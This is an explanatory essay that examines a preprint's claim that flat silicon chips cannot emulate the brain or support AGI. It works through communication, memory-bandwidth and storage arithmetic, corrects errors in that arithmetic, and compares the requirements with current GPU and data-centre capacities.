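# Can AGI Run on Conventional Chips? Brain Emulation, Hardware Limits and the Claim That Scaling Is Enough

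## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. The companies trying to build one mostly take a kind of neural network called the transformer, make it larger, train it on more data, and run it on more of the silicon chips they already use. Some researchers doubt that those chips can support AGI. Ordinary processors are flat and keep memory separate from computation, while a brain is a three-dimensional mesh of cells whose connections do both. On this view, the two are so different that no number of processors will produce a general intelligence.

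The fullest version of the argument is Jyotiprakash Mishra's *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), an eight-page preprint from the Goa campus of the Birla Institute of Technology and Science. In December 2025, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers made the related argument that physics will soon stop AI from scaling at all. Both arguments are about the *substrate*, the physical hardware that a computation runs on.

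### Processors and transformers

Nearly every computer since the 1940s has followed a design named after the mathematician John von Neumann. A processor does the arithmetic, a separate memory holds both data and instructions, and a connection carries numbers between them. In *Function-level computing* (1982), John Backus, the IBM researcher who created Fortran, described a program that calculates a bill from lists of prices and quantities. The machine fetches one price and one quantity, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total, and repeats. It processes a thousand items one at a time, even though no multiplication depends on any other.

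Backus had named the problem in his 1977 Turing Award lecture, published in 1978. He described a tube between processor and memory that passes one word of data at a time and wrote, in a passage quoted by the blog Wordyard (2007), "I propose to call this tube the von Neumann bottleneck." The term now covers any limit on speed or energy that comes from moving data between processor and memory. Backus worried mostly about the cost of software, because word-at-a-time machines had led to word-at-a-time programming languages, and his remedy was a different style of programming. *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), a memo filed under the initials JMC, objects that parallelism is what solves the bottleneck, and that programmers can have parallelism in either style.

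Parallelism is roughly what the industry went on to build. A conventional processor has about ten cores in Mishra's comparison. A GPU, the main chip for training and running AI models, has about ten thousand, and they carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once. A GPU also exchanges data with memory much faster. The Nvidia H100, a 2022 design that Mishra takes as the benchmark, can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), vertical stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The textbook picture of data moving one word at a time therefore no longer fits. But memory is still separate from the processor, so every number has to travel between them, and Mishra estimates that an access to off-chip memory uses about ten times as much energy as the arithmetic.

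In AI, these chips now mostly run transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Every layer combines each piece's numbers with those of the pieces before it, counting the relevant ones more heavily, and then puts the result through another round of multiplication. The network finally outputs a probability for each possible next piece. The multipliers inside the network, its *weights*, start out random. Training compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to Maximilian Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the predictions improve as developers scale this process up. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers in a predictable order, which GPUs do very well.

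### The brain, and what it would take to copy one

A neuron adds up the signals it receives and, if the total passes a threshold, sends a brief electrical pulse to other neurons across junctions called synapses. The number of neurons it sends to is its *fan-out*. Mishra's calculations start from four conventional figures for the brain: 86 billion neurons, an average fan-out of about 7,000, about 10¹⁴ synapses, and a power use of about 20 watts.

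The usual figures for the brain's neuron count and power use are less certain than their popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the neuron count to a 2009 study of four male brains, and calculated that a sample of four can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, gives 61 to 73 billion. The power figure of about 20 watts matches the food budget of about 400 kilocalories a day given in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, which argued earlier that a superhuman AI would need too much energy on present chips, puts the brain at 12 watts. Differences of this size don't affect the dispute.

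The fan-out is a worse problem because Mishra's figures are inconsistent. Multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 gives 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, six times the total in the same paper. The 7,000 seems to have been taken out of context. In BioNumbers' *Average number of synaptic connections each neocortical neuron has*, an entry in a Harvard database, it applies to the roughly 20 billion neurons of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Most neurons are elsewhere. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites a count that puts 69 billion of the 86 billion in the cerebellum, where the most common cells have only a handful of synapses each. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* notes what appears to be the same mistake in Wikipedia and estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses for the whole brain, or 2,000 to 4,000 per neuron. Any calculation that multiplies all the neurons by 7,000 is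 therefore two or three times too high, though this error is small compared with the hundredfold or thousandfold gaps that Mishra reports.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a *simulation* if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an *emulation* only if it does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. Researchers also use "brain-scale simulation" more loosely, for any running model with about as many neurons or synapses as a brain, whether or not it behaves like one.

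How much detail a brain emulation needs is unsettled. Schons's working standard for a faithful emulation includes a verified wiring diagram, many cell types (some of them not neurons), neurons with several internal compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals, and a virtual body. Mishra's much simpler model is a graph of threshold units joined by weighted links. That simplicity strengthens Mishra's case about computing resources, because if the simple model needs more than today's chips can provide, a faithful one will need even more.

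It also leaves out the shortage of biological data, which specialists rank as a greater obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues agree with Mishra that memory and the links between chips are the main hardware limits on simulating mammal-sized brains, but they consider the lack of data "more fundamental". By late 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams only for very small animals, such as worms, fruit flies and the larva of a sea squirt. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses was about a cubic millimetre, so even a perfect computer would lack the data to emulate a whole human brain.

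### Mishra's barriers and their small print

Mishra argues that conventional silicon is structurally mismatched to the brain in ways that more chips and smaller transistors will not fix, and cites three barriers as evidence.

- Communication: the brain's wiring uses three dimensions and a chip's uses two, so a flat chip has to squeeze the same traffic through a narrower middle and move extra data at every step.
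- Memory bandwidth: when a neuron fires, a conventional machine must update each of its 7,000 or so targets by way of memory, which for a whole brain takes more than 10¹⁵ bytes per second, about 1,400 times what one H100 can deliver.
- Energy: a silicon emulation would draw somewhere between 60 kilowatts and 6 megawatts, against the brain's 20 watts.

As an alternative, Mishra sketches a machine that stacks layers of *neuromorphic* circuits and uses light to carry long-distance signals. Neuromorphic circuits imitate neurons and synapses and usually keep memory and computation together. This part of the idea goes back to Carver Mead's *Neuromorphic electronic systems* (1990). Mead argued that for many problems, especially those with messy input, biological solutions are many orders of magnitude more effective than digital ones. He attributed the advantage to computing directly with physics,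 using the relative values of analogue signals instead of exact digits. His argument is about how well each approach works on certain problems, and does not by itself imply that digital machines cannot be intelligent.

*The Dimensionality Gap* is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Sciety, a website that gathers public reviews of preprints, had none for it in May 2026, and no published reply has been found. The lack of response is weak evidence for or against the paper's claims, since most preprints get no reply.

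Mishra's framing is much broader than the analysis. The title refers to barriers to AGI, and the abstract opens with the belief that more parameters, GPUs and data will eventually produce human-level general intelligence, followed by "We challenge this assumption". These suggest a case against today's AI programme, but Mishra withdraws most of this in the limitations section, writing that routes to AGI through scaling transformers "are not addressed by our analysis". The brain is a benchmark because it is the only known general intelligence, and other substrates might achieve general intelligence through entirely different mechanisms. Emulation also might not be enough for AGI, which might need a body, a childhood or a social world as well.

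Mishra also describes the barriers less strongly as the paper goes on. In the introduction, Mishra calls brain-scale emulation on flat silicon infeasible "at any realistic engineering timescale". In the limitations, Mishra calls the barriers "lower bounds, not impossibility proofs" and says a large enough cluster of GPUs could in principle overcome all three. Mishra puts that cluster at between 10,000 and a million current GPUs, drawing megawatts, and calls it impractical. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what someone would pay, which a theorem about dimensions can't establish.

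Mishra also includes some of these disclaimers in the abstract, and in the conclusion limits the verdict on GPUs to "the brain-emulation path to AGI". But the preprint doesn't explain how that verdict bears on the assumption it sets out to challenge.

### Three claims that travel together

Much of the confusion clears up once three statements are apart:

1. Brain emulation is infeasible on today's flat silicon chips.
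2. AGI requires brain emulation.
3. Larger transformers, with more computing power and data, will reach AGI without any fundamentally new idea. (This is the scaling-is-enough assumption.)

Mishra argues for the first claim and, in the opening lines, attacks the last. The middle claim would connect them, but Mishra does not defend it. Suppose every calculation in the preprint is right and nobody ever emulates a brain on GPUs. If a system can do the cognitive work of people without copying a brain, the difficulty of copying one is no obstacle to building that system, just as the difficulty of making a mechanical bird was no obstacle to building aircraft. If AGI does need a copied brain, the calculations are a very serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach it with transformers on GPUs.

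Even people who want to build brain emulations do not usually take that middle step. Schons, who led the work on the *State of Brain Emulation* report, writes that language models "may reach human‑scale intelligence by imitating us", but that they are not digital human brains. He describes them as very successful simulations.

A weaker, more defensible version of the middle claim is that AGI need not copy the brain, but any general intelligence must move about as much information, between about as many parts, as the brain does. Mishra's bandwidth and energy figures would then apply to transformers after all. This version would need its own evidence, and Mishra offers none beyond the observation that the brain is the only general intelligence we know.

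Sceptics about scaling could still be right even if Mishra's barriers can be overcome, because transformers could fall short of AGI for reasons unrelated to chip design. Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, declared that pure scaling had already failed to produce AGI after an investment of roughly half a trillion dollars. This was an opinion piece, and it is nearly two years old in a fast-moving field, but his criticism concerns what scaling can achieve on any hardware.

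### What would count as AGI

Mishra never defines AGI beyond "human-level general intelligence", but the relevance of energy efficiency depends on the definition. If AGI means doing nearly all cognitive work, a building full of GPUs that can do that work qualifies, however much electricity it uses, and the brain's 20 watts is relevant only to running costs. Some definitions also include physical work. A robot has to react in time and may have to carry its own power supply, so under those definitions efficiency is part of the problem, and a chip that works well in a data centre may not be suitable for a robot.

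Other definitions also consider how a system does the work. Some critics count a system as generally intelligent only if it learns new things about as quickly as people do. A model could fail that test even while it outperforms professionals at tasks it has already learned. Others object to the method itself, as in the *Nature* letter *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). A high test score would not answer that objection. Consciousness, which Mishra lists among the things emulation might not deliver, is even harder to assess because there is no agreed test for it.

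The more a definition of AGI specifies about how brains work, the closer "AGI requires brain emulation" comes to being true by definition. Mishra's barriers would then count against scaling almost automatically, but they would no longer address what most people betting on larger transformers predict, which is a machine that can do the work people do, whether or not it resembles a brain.

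## Does a flat chip make brain-like wiring too costly?

Mishra's first barrier is that a flat chip would have to move extra data to imitate three-dimensional wiring, and Mishra says no software can avoid this. The argument starts from sound results in chip layout theory, but Mishra makes several mistakes in applying them and relies on assumptions about brains and computers that are only partly true.

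### Where the penalty comes from

A network's *bisection width* is the smallest number of connections that must be cut to split it into two equal halves. Thompson (1980), in *A Complexity Theory for VLSI*, gives some simple examples. A row of parts, each joined to the next, has a bisection width of 1, and a square grid with n parts on each side has a width of about n. *Bisection bandwidth* is the most data that can cross this minimum cut each second. It limits any computation in which the two halves need a lot of information from each other, because all of that information has to pass through the cut.

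Thompson's thesis was early work on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which packs many thousands of transistors onto one chip. It models a chip as a grid of squares, each just wide enough for one wire. A square chip of A squares is √A squares across, so a line down the middle crosses at most about √A wires. Thompson also proved that a network with bisection width w needs a chip area of at least w²/4. The three-dimensional extension Mishra uses comes from F. T. Leighton's 1983 book *Complexity Issues in VLSI*.

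If a million parts form a cube, with 100 along each edge and each part joined to its neighbours, a cut through the middle severs 100 × 100 = 10,000 connections. If the same parts form a flat square, with 1,000 along each side, the cut severs only 1,000. The third dimension therefore lets the cube pass ten times as much data between its halves.

A cube of N parts has N^(1/3) parts along each edge, so a cut through its middle crosses N^(2/3) parts. A cut through the middle of a square of N parts crosses N^(1/2). The flat layout's disadvantage is the ratio of the two, N^(2/3) / N^(1/2) = N^(1/6), which is about 66 for the brain's 86 billion neurons. If the brain's traffic filled a three-dimensional cut, and a flat machine had wires of the same speed, the traffic would take about 66 times as long to get across.

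Mishra also points out that the brain's network is *non-planar*, meaning it can't be drawn on paper without lines crossing, but so are computer circuits. Wires can cross at right angles even on Thompson's simplest chip, which has a single layer of wiring, so crossings take up room but don't make a circuit impossible.

### Errors in the calculation

Mishra's preprint gives N^(1/6) as 660, which is ten times too large, and every later figure for this barrier inherits the error.

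Mishra next multiplies by the fan-out of 7,000, assuming that every connection across the middle of the brain carries 7,000 messages at each step, one for each of the neuron's targets. The paper derives two bounds from this. The one in the abstract is the number of messages crossing the cut, N^(2/3) × 7,000, or about 140 billion. The proposition in the body divides this number by the N^(1/2) wires available on a flat chip to get N^(1/6) × 7,000, or about 465,000 with the arithmetic corrected. This is the number of rounds the chip needs if each wire carries one message per round. Mishra describes both as additional data movement, though they measure different things and differ by a factor of nearly 300,000.

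Mishra makes a larger error by treating the number of rounds as extra work for each neuron that fires. The 465,000 rounds are enough to clear the whole network's traffic. Multiplying the uncorrected figure, 4.6 million, by 10 billion firing neurons a second gives 4.6 × 10¹⁶ "excess" data movements, which counts the same congestion 10 billion times.

The result can't be right on the paper's own terms. If 86 billion neurons fire once a second and each reaches 7,000 others, the brain has about 6 × 10¹⁴ *synaptic events* a second, where each event is one spike arriving at one synapse. The supposed excess is more than 70 times that number. A message that passed through many relays might reasonably count many times, but Mishra says the bound leaves out such relaying. The number of firing neurons is also doubtful. Mishra derives 10¹⁰ from 10¹¹ active neurons firing 10 times a second, which would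 give 10¹² spikes a second, and then assumes one spike per neuron per second for the next barrier.

A corrected version of Mishra's calculation keeps the 140 billion messages but assumes that neurons fire once a second, so only one in a thousand sends a message in any given millisecond. About 140 million messages then have to cross the cut in that millisecond. If each message is 32 bits and the flat chip's 293,000 wires run at the 2 gigahertz that Mishra lists for a GPU, the messages cross in about 7 microseconds, less than a hundredth of the time available. Real wires would perform worse than these idealised ones, and the formula leaves out constant factors that could be large. Still, the corrected calculation gives no sign of a barrier.

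### One spike can travel as one message

The corrected calculation is still too pessimistic, because it keeps the 7,000 messages per neuron. In the brain, a single axon, the neuron's output fibre, crosses the middle and branches on the far side, so the neuron doesn't send a separate signal across for every target.

Machines can also bring a signal into a region once and split it there. Partzsch and Schüffny (2015), in *Network-driven design principles for neuromorphic systems*, note that counting every connection separately ignores this more efficient option, so they count each sender only once per region. SpiNNaker, a machine that simulates spiking neurons on large numbers of small conventional processors, has this built into its hardware. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* describes how a router on each SpiNNaker chip looks up an arriving packet in a table, then passes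 copies to neighbouring chips, to processors on the same chip, or to both. The 7,000 updates still have to happen after the spike arrives, but the traffic they create is then to and from memory inside the receiving machine.

Electronic wires can also each carry spikes from many neurons, an advantage that Mishra's comparison omits. An axon carries the spikes of one neuron, perhaps one a second. On the neuromorphic chip that *SENECA* describes, neurons take turns on shared wires, and each spike is labelled with its sender. At 2 gigahertz, a single wire could in principle carry 62 million 32-bit spikes a second, enough for 62 million such axons. Comparing the number of wires on a chip with the number of axons in the brain therefore makes the chip look much worse than it is.

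How much spike data does a whole brain produce? With one spike per neuron per second and four bytes per spike, the total is

86 billion × 1 × 4 bytes = 344 billion bytes, or 344 gigabytes, per second.

Four bytes is slightly too few to give all 86 billion neurons different labels, so the receiver would have to infer part of the label from the packet's origin. SpiNNaker's packets are 40 or 72 bits long, according to *Breaking the millisecond barrier on SpiNNaker*. At 40 bits per packet, the total would be 430 gigabytes per second.

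The simplest way to deliver these spikes is to send all of them to every machine and let each machine discard those it doesn't need. Every machine then receives 344 gigabytes per second, and adding machines doesn't reduce the load on any of them. Current hardware can't handle this load at the brain's own speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a network the size of the human brain on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Each of LineShine's *nodes*, the separate computers that make it up, has a network capacity of 200 gigabytes per second.

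But a neuron with 7,000 targets can have them on at most 7,000 of the 18,432 nodes that Feng and colleagues used. If the simulation sent each spike only to nodes with a target, the average load would be at most 131 gigabytes per second per node, even with the neurons scattered at random. If a typical neuron's targets were on 100 nodes, the load would fall to about 2 gigabytes per second. So the communication load depends heavily on where the simulation puts its neurons.

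Simulation software already uses this. *OACM* (2026) places each brain area on processors that are close together in the network, and puts areas with many connections near each other. The common *round-robin* method instead assigns neurons to processors in turn, which balances the work but ignores which neurons are connected.

Messages can still arrive slowly when total traffic is low. Feng and colleagues report that network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, while the average message in their simulation held 357 bytes. They therefore bundle messages going the same way and forward them through intermediate nodes. This difficulty for brain simulation arises because spikes are small and scattered, so a three-dimensional chip would have the same problem.

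### How local is the brain's wiring?

If the brain connected its neurons at random, clever placement would achieve little. How much it can achieve depends on how many connections stay close to home, and engineers have a standard way to measure that. *Rent's rule*, first noticed in computer circuits in the 1960s, relates the number of parts in a block to the number of connections that leave it:

connections leaving = a × (parts inside)^p

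Here a is a constant and p is the *Rent exponent*. When parts connect only to near neighbours, the number of connections leaving a block scales with the size of its boundary, so p is 1/2 in two dimensions and 2/3 in three. Random wiring pushes p towards 1. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, a study of the fruit fly, describes the rule as an observed regularity that has no underlying theory but holds roughly for almost every system in which anyone has measured it.

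Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, compared a computer circuit with a worm's nervous system and with maps of human brain connections from two kinds of scan. They repeatedly divided each network, cutting as few connections as possible, and counted the connections they cut.

| Network | Parts | Rent exponent |
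|---|---:|---:|
| Computer circuit | 440 circuit elements | 0.73 |
| *C. elegans* worm | 277 neurons | 0.77 |
| Human brain, conventional MRI | 104 regions | 0.75 |
| Human brain, diffusion imaging | 1,000 regions | 0.78 |

These results support Mishra's argument in one way, because the human exponents are above 2/3, which means the brain has more long-distance wiring than a simple three-dimensional grid. If an exponent of 0.78 held down to single neurons, the flat layout's disadvantage would be N^0.28, or more than 1,000, instead of 66.

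But the circuit's exponent is almost the same as the brain's, within the margins of error, and the circuit was designed for a flat chip, so engineers evidently can lay out networks of this complexity on a surface. Long connections take up space in the brain too. Bassett and colleagues used the human exponents to predict how the volume of white matter, which is mostly long-distance fibres, grows relative to grey matter in mammals of different sizes, and their predictions fitted the data well. In both the brain and the circuit, total wiring was close to the minimum for the pattern of connections, though a simpler pattern would have needed less.

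The human figures may not hold for individual neurons, since even the larger map has only 1,000 regions. *The fractal brain* says it is not yet known whether Rent's rule applies to the mammalian neocortex. A count of fibres is a more useful guide to the number of long connections.

In *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, Rosen and Halgren (2022) estimated how many axons connect areas of the human cortex. Diffusion MRI tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres and shows which areas have stronger connections, but not how many axons those connections contain. Rosen and Halgren used the corpus callosum, the thick band that joins the brain's two hemispheres, to convert connection strength into a number of axons. Microscope studies had measured how densely axons are packed there, so they could estimate its total number of axons and compare that with the signal in scans of 1,065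 people.

They estimated that the corpus callosum contains about 260 million axons. They divided the cortex into 360 areas and found that fewer than 22% of its pyramidal cells, the main long-distance neurons, send an axon out of their own area, and fewer than 11% send one beyond the neighboring areas. A typical pair of areas in the same hemisphere shares about 6,200 axons. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022), in *The highways and byways of the brain*, called the numbers astoundingly small.

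The number of axons crossing a cut through the brain determines roughly how much traffic crosses it. If each axon fires once per second and each spike takes four bytes, the whole corpus callosum carries about 1 gigabyte per second, which is about 4% of the capacity of one of the eight network connections on a LineShine node. Rosen and Halgren estimate that 2.4 billion axons run between the cortex's 360 areas, and at the same rate these would carry about 10 gigabytes per second in total. If each area had its own group of machines, each group would have plenty of internal traffic but would exchange fairly little with the others.

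These estimates don't cover the cerebellum. Rosen and Halgren think their counts for individual pairs of areas are probably right to within a factor of ten, and a second method of tracing the fibres gave 110 million axons in the callosum. Neurons might also fire more often than once a second, but even ten times the traffic would be manageable. The main finding agrees with *Scale-free behavior of weight distributions of connectomes* (2024), which reports that the number of human white-matter tracts falls exponentially with length, dropping to about a third with every 16 millimetres. The decline is steeper beyond 40 millimetres, possibly because scans have trouble following long fibres.

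The callosum figure also shows how rough Mishra's formula is. For 86 billion neurons, N^(2/3) is about 19 million, but the callosum alone has some 13 times as many axons. The formula describes how the number of connections crossing a cut grows with the size of the network. Calculating the number of fibres in an actual brain, or the slowdown on an actual machine, would require constants that Mishra doesn't supply.

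### Computers are not completely flat

The transistors on a standard processor lie in one plane, but the wires are stacked in layers above them. Thompson noted in 1980 that chips had at most two layers of wiring, and showed that k layers can reduce the area a network needs by a factor of at most k². Equivalently, a chip of fixed size can have up to k times as many wires across its middle. Advanced processors now have more than a dozen layers. Some supply power and others handle short local connections, so the full benefit isn't available in practice. The extra layers still offset a good part of the penalty, which is only 66 before they are counted.

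Nor would anyone put a whole brain on one chip. Mishra's own estimate is a cluster of 10,000 to a million GPUs. Divided among 10,000 chips, the brain comes to 8.6 million neurons on each, and N^(1/6) for a network of that size is 14. With a million chips it is about 7. Flatness imposes its penalty only within each chip, since the cables between chips can run up, down and across a building. (Data-centre halls are wide and low, so they are hardly cubes, and a chip can exchange much less data with other chips than it can move internally. That second limit is a serious one for engineers, but it comes from the number and speed of the connections at the chip's edge.)

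Layout theory also suggests that a data centre could imitate the brain efficiently without cables arranged like the brain's. *VLSI Theory and Parallel Supercomputing* (Leiserson, 1989) describes how the study of flat chips led to networks that are *universal* for a given area or volume, meaning that they can stand in for any other network of that size without losing much speed. The best-known example is the *fat-tree*, which Leiserson introduced in 1985. It connects processors as the leaves of a tree whose links get thicker towards the top, so traffic between the two halves doesn't have to pass through a single thin link, as it would in an ordinary tree.

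Leiserson proved that a fat-tree can deliver any set of messages almost as fast as any other network of the same volume. The slowdown grows at most with the cube of the logarithm of the number of processors. That growth is very slow, but the guarantee is loose at practical sizes, since the cube of the base-2 logarithm is about 8,000 for a million processors. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the long-run trend than about the speed of a particular machine. It does rule out the idea that a special three-dimensional wiring pattern has an advantage over every general-purpose network of equal volume that keeps growing in proportion to N^(1/6). Fat-trees are in everyday use, and LineShine's network is one.

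A flat chip needs longer wires between distant parts, which take up silicon and use energy, and a simulation runs badly if it scatters connected neurons across the machine. But reducing the capacity of a cut by a factor of 7 or 14 slows the machine only if traffic comes close to filling the cut, and neurons that fire about once a second leave most of that capacity unused.

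## Is memory bandwidth a barrier or a bill?

When a spike reaches the right chip, the chip still has to update every neuron that the spike affects. In a brain, the branches of one axon do this at nearly the same moment. A conventional machine works through a list. For each target it fetches the strength of the connection from memory and writes back the new state of the receiving neuron. Mishra's second barrier is the memory bandwidth this takes, which the preprint calculates by multiplying four numbers:

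neurons × firing rate × fan-out × bytes per update
= 86 billion × 1 per second × 7,000 × 8 bytes
≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second

The eight bytes are a four-byte weight to read and a four-byte state to write. The result is 4.8 petabytes, or 4,800 terabytes (TB), per second. Dividing this by one H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second gives the 1,400-fold shortfall.

That shortfall compares a whole brain with a single GPU. Supplying enough bandwidth takes about 1,400 GPUs. Their bandwidths add up because each GPU can store the incoming connections of its own neurons and read only its own memory.

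Mishra also tries a firing rate of 0.1 per second, to allow for the many neurons that are nearly silent. This lowers the required memory bandwidth to 480 TB per second, which about 140 GPUs could supply. Mishra estimates that closing this 140-fold gap will take 20 to 30 years, with bandwidth growing at 25% a year. That estimate is for a single chip doing the whole job, so anyone who can buy 140 chips doesn't have to wait.

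(The count of 140 is too low for many simulators, because the formula covers only spikes. These programs also update every neuron at every time step, whether or not it has fired. With steps of one millisecond and eight bytes per neuron, that adds about 0.7 PB per second, or 200 more GPUs, which more than doubles the total.)

### Scattered access and storage

Mishra's better argument is that real programs would achieve far less than the advertised bandwidth. GPU memory is fast when a program reads long runs of neighbouring addresses. It delivers data in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so a program that uses only one four-byte weight from each block wastes at least seven-eighths of what it fetches. Jumping between distant addresses causes further delays. Mishra estimates that scattered access runs at 1 to 10% of peak speed. If that is right, emulating the brain would take between 14,000 and 140,000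 H100s.

The size of this penalty depends on how the simulation distributes its neurons across GPUs. A programmer can store the weights of one neuron's connections side by side on each GPU. If the neuron's 7,000 targets are on 100 GPUs, each GPU holds about 70 of them, and their weights form a run of 280 bytes. If the targets are spread at random over tens of thousands of GPUs, most runs shrink to a single weight and Mishra's penalty applies in full. Placing a neuron's targets on fewer GPUs therefore makes memory access more efficient as well as reducing traffic between chips.

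The writes would still be scattered, but across a much smaller area of memory. At four bytes each, the states of all 86 billion neurons take up 344 gigabytes. Divided among a cluster of 30,000 GPUs, that is about 11 megabytes per GPU, small enough to fit in the fast memory on the chip.

Storing the weights takes more GPUs than meeting the bandwidth requirement. Mishra notes in the methods section that 10¹⁴ weights of four bytes each take 400 TB, but uses the figure only to show that they won't fit on a chip. At 80 GB per H100, they would fill 5,000 GPUs. But the bandwidth calculation uses the higher of Mishra's two synapse counts, 6 × 10¹⁴. Storing that many weights takes 2.4 PB, or about 30,000 GPUs. Using the lower count throughout would cut the bandwidth requirement to 0.8 PB per second, or about 240 GPUs. These totals cover only the weights. Recording where each connection leads could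 double them, and storing the weights less precisely could halve them.

A machine with enough memory to hold a brain also has a lot of bandwidth. An H100 can read its entire memory about 42 times a second. If neurons fire once a second, the simulation uses each four-byte weight once a second and moves eight bytes each time, equivalent to reading the full memory twice. That is about 5% of the chip's bandwidth, in the middle of Mishra's range for scattered access.

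This comparison doesn't depend on the number of neurons, because a bigger brain needs more GPUs to store it, and they supply the extra bandwidth it needs. Mishra presents the second barrier as a scaling barrier, but the margin is the same for a mouse as for a human if their neurons fire at the same rate. The firing rate matters much more. At 10 spikes per second, the rate Mishra mentions when calculating the first barrier, the simulation would need about half of the peak bandwidth, and scattered access would then be a serious problem. If scattered access achieved only 1% of peak bandwidth, the simulation would take 1.4 million H100s.

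### What the machines of 2026 provide

According to Nvidia's specifications, each current Rubin GPU has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory and a bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second, nearly six times that of an H100. A rack of 72 has 20.7 TB of this memory and a combined bandwidth of 1.4 PB per second. Four racks running at full speed would therefore reach Mishra's 4.8 PB per second, but storing 2.4 PB of weights would take about 116 racks.

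| Requirement | H100 GPUs | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bandwidth at 0.1 spikes per second, full speed | 140 | 25 |
| Bandwidth at 1 spike per second, full speed | 1,400 | 250 |
| The same, at 10% of peak | 14,000 | 2,500 |
| The same, at 1% of peak | 140,000 | 25,000 |
| Storage for 10¹⁴ weights | 5,000 | 1,400 |
| Storage for 6 × 10¹⁴ weights | 30,000 | 8,300 |

Nvidia also says a 100-megawatt data centre built from these racks would have 40,000 GPUs, 12 PB of high-bandwidth memory and 800 PB per second of bandwidth. At 1% of peak bandwidth, it would still deliver 8 PB per second. It would meet Mishra's most pessimistic version of the requirement at one spike per second and have five times the necessary storage.

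The largest sites are about ten times as big. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the leader, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November. Epoch AI, a research group, also ranks sites by arithmetic speed. On that measure the record in late May 2026 was equivalent to 760,000 H100s, and it had been doubling every seven months since August 2024. (Two sites with equal arithmetic speed can have different amounts of memory, so the conversion is rough.)

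Mishra calls a cluster of 10,000 to a million GPUs impractical. In September, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI alone was nearing a total of 1.44 million, so AI companies can build at that scale. A brain emulation would still be expensive. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 30,000 H100s needed for storage would cost $900 million, excluding buildings, networking and electricity.

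Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped worldwide since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB per second, and that the total is growing 4.1-fold a year. This total is nearly 15,000 times Mishra's requirement for one brain, although some of the chips may never go into service and older ones wear out.

A few companies give up memory capacity for speed. Cerebras builds a processor from an entire wafer of silicon, which other manufacturers would cut into many chips. It places SRAM, a fast but bulky kind of memory, on the wafer among 900,000 processing cores. The version that Cerebras (2026) announced in August moves 43.2 PB per second, nine times the bandwidth that Mishra calculates for a whole brain. Even the previous version, at 21.6 PB per second, had four times the required bandwidth.

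But the wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, enough for 11 billion four-byte weights. Storing 10¹⁴ weights would take about 9,000 wafers and storing 6 × 10¹⁴ would take about 55,000, and nearly all of the wafers' bandwidth would go unused.

Language models run into the same limit on a smaller scale. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate that a model with 1.6 trillion weights needs at least about 20 wafers to handle very long documents. Like Cerebras, the chip company Groq built processors around SRAM. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), both companies later had to add off-chip DRAM, the slower, denser memory that ordinary computers use. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes SRAM designs as trading capacity for bandwidth, and so eventually needing many chips per model.

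### Why GPUs fit transformers and not brains

Counting GPUs shows that the second barrier can be overcome, but not how badly a GPU would do the job. That depends on *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory.

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that Nvidia's headline figure is twice as high because it assumes the chip skips half of the multiplications, a shortcut they say no one uses. The chip's memory can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the chip can do about 295 operations for each byte it receives. A program with a lower arithmetic intensity than that leaves the chip waiting for data.

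Suppose a transformer stores each weight as a two-byte (16-bit) number. To process one piece of text, or *token*, the chip multiplies the weight by a number and adds the product to a total. That is two operations for two bytes, or one per byte, and at that rate the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. If the model processes 300 tokens together, the chip can fetch the weight once and use it 300 times. This raises the intensity to 300 operations per byte, which is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

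Training supplies far more tokens than this. The whole text is already available, so the model can process every position in many passages at once. The same is true when a trained model processes a long prompt.

A spiking network does about one addition for every eight bytes it moves, an arithmetic intensity of 0.125. With its memory running at full speed, an H100 would perform only about 420 billion of these additions a second, or 0.04% of its arithmetic capacity. The buyer of a brain-emulating GPU cluster would pay for arithmetic units that are almost always idle. Each fetch from memory also uses energy.

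The simulated network can't reuse its weights the way a transformer does. After a neuron fires, the simulation won't need that neuron's connections again for about a second on average. In that time the GPU has to fetch the connection weights of millions of other neurons, which leaves no room on the chip to keep the first ones. The simulation also can't work on many moments at once, because what the neurons do next depends on what they have just done.

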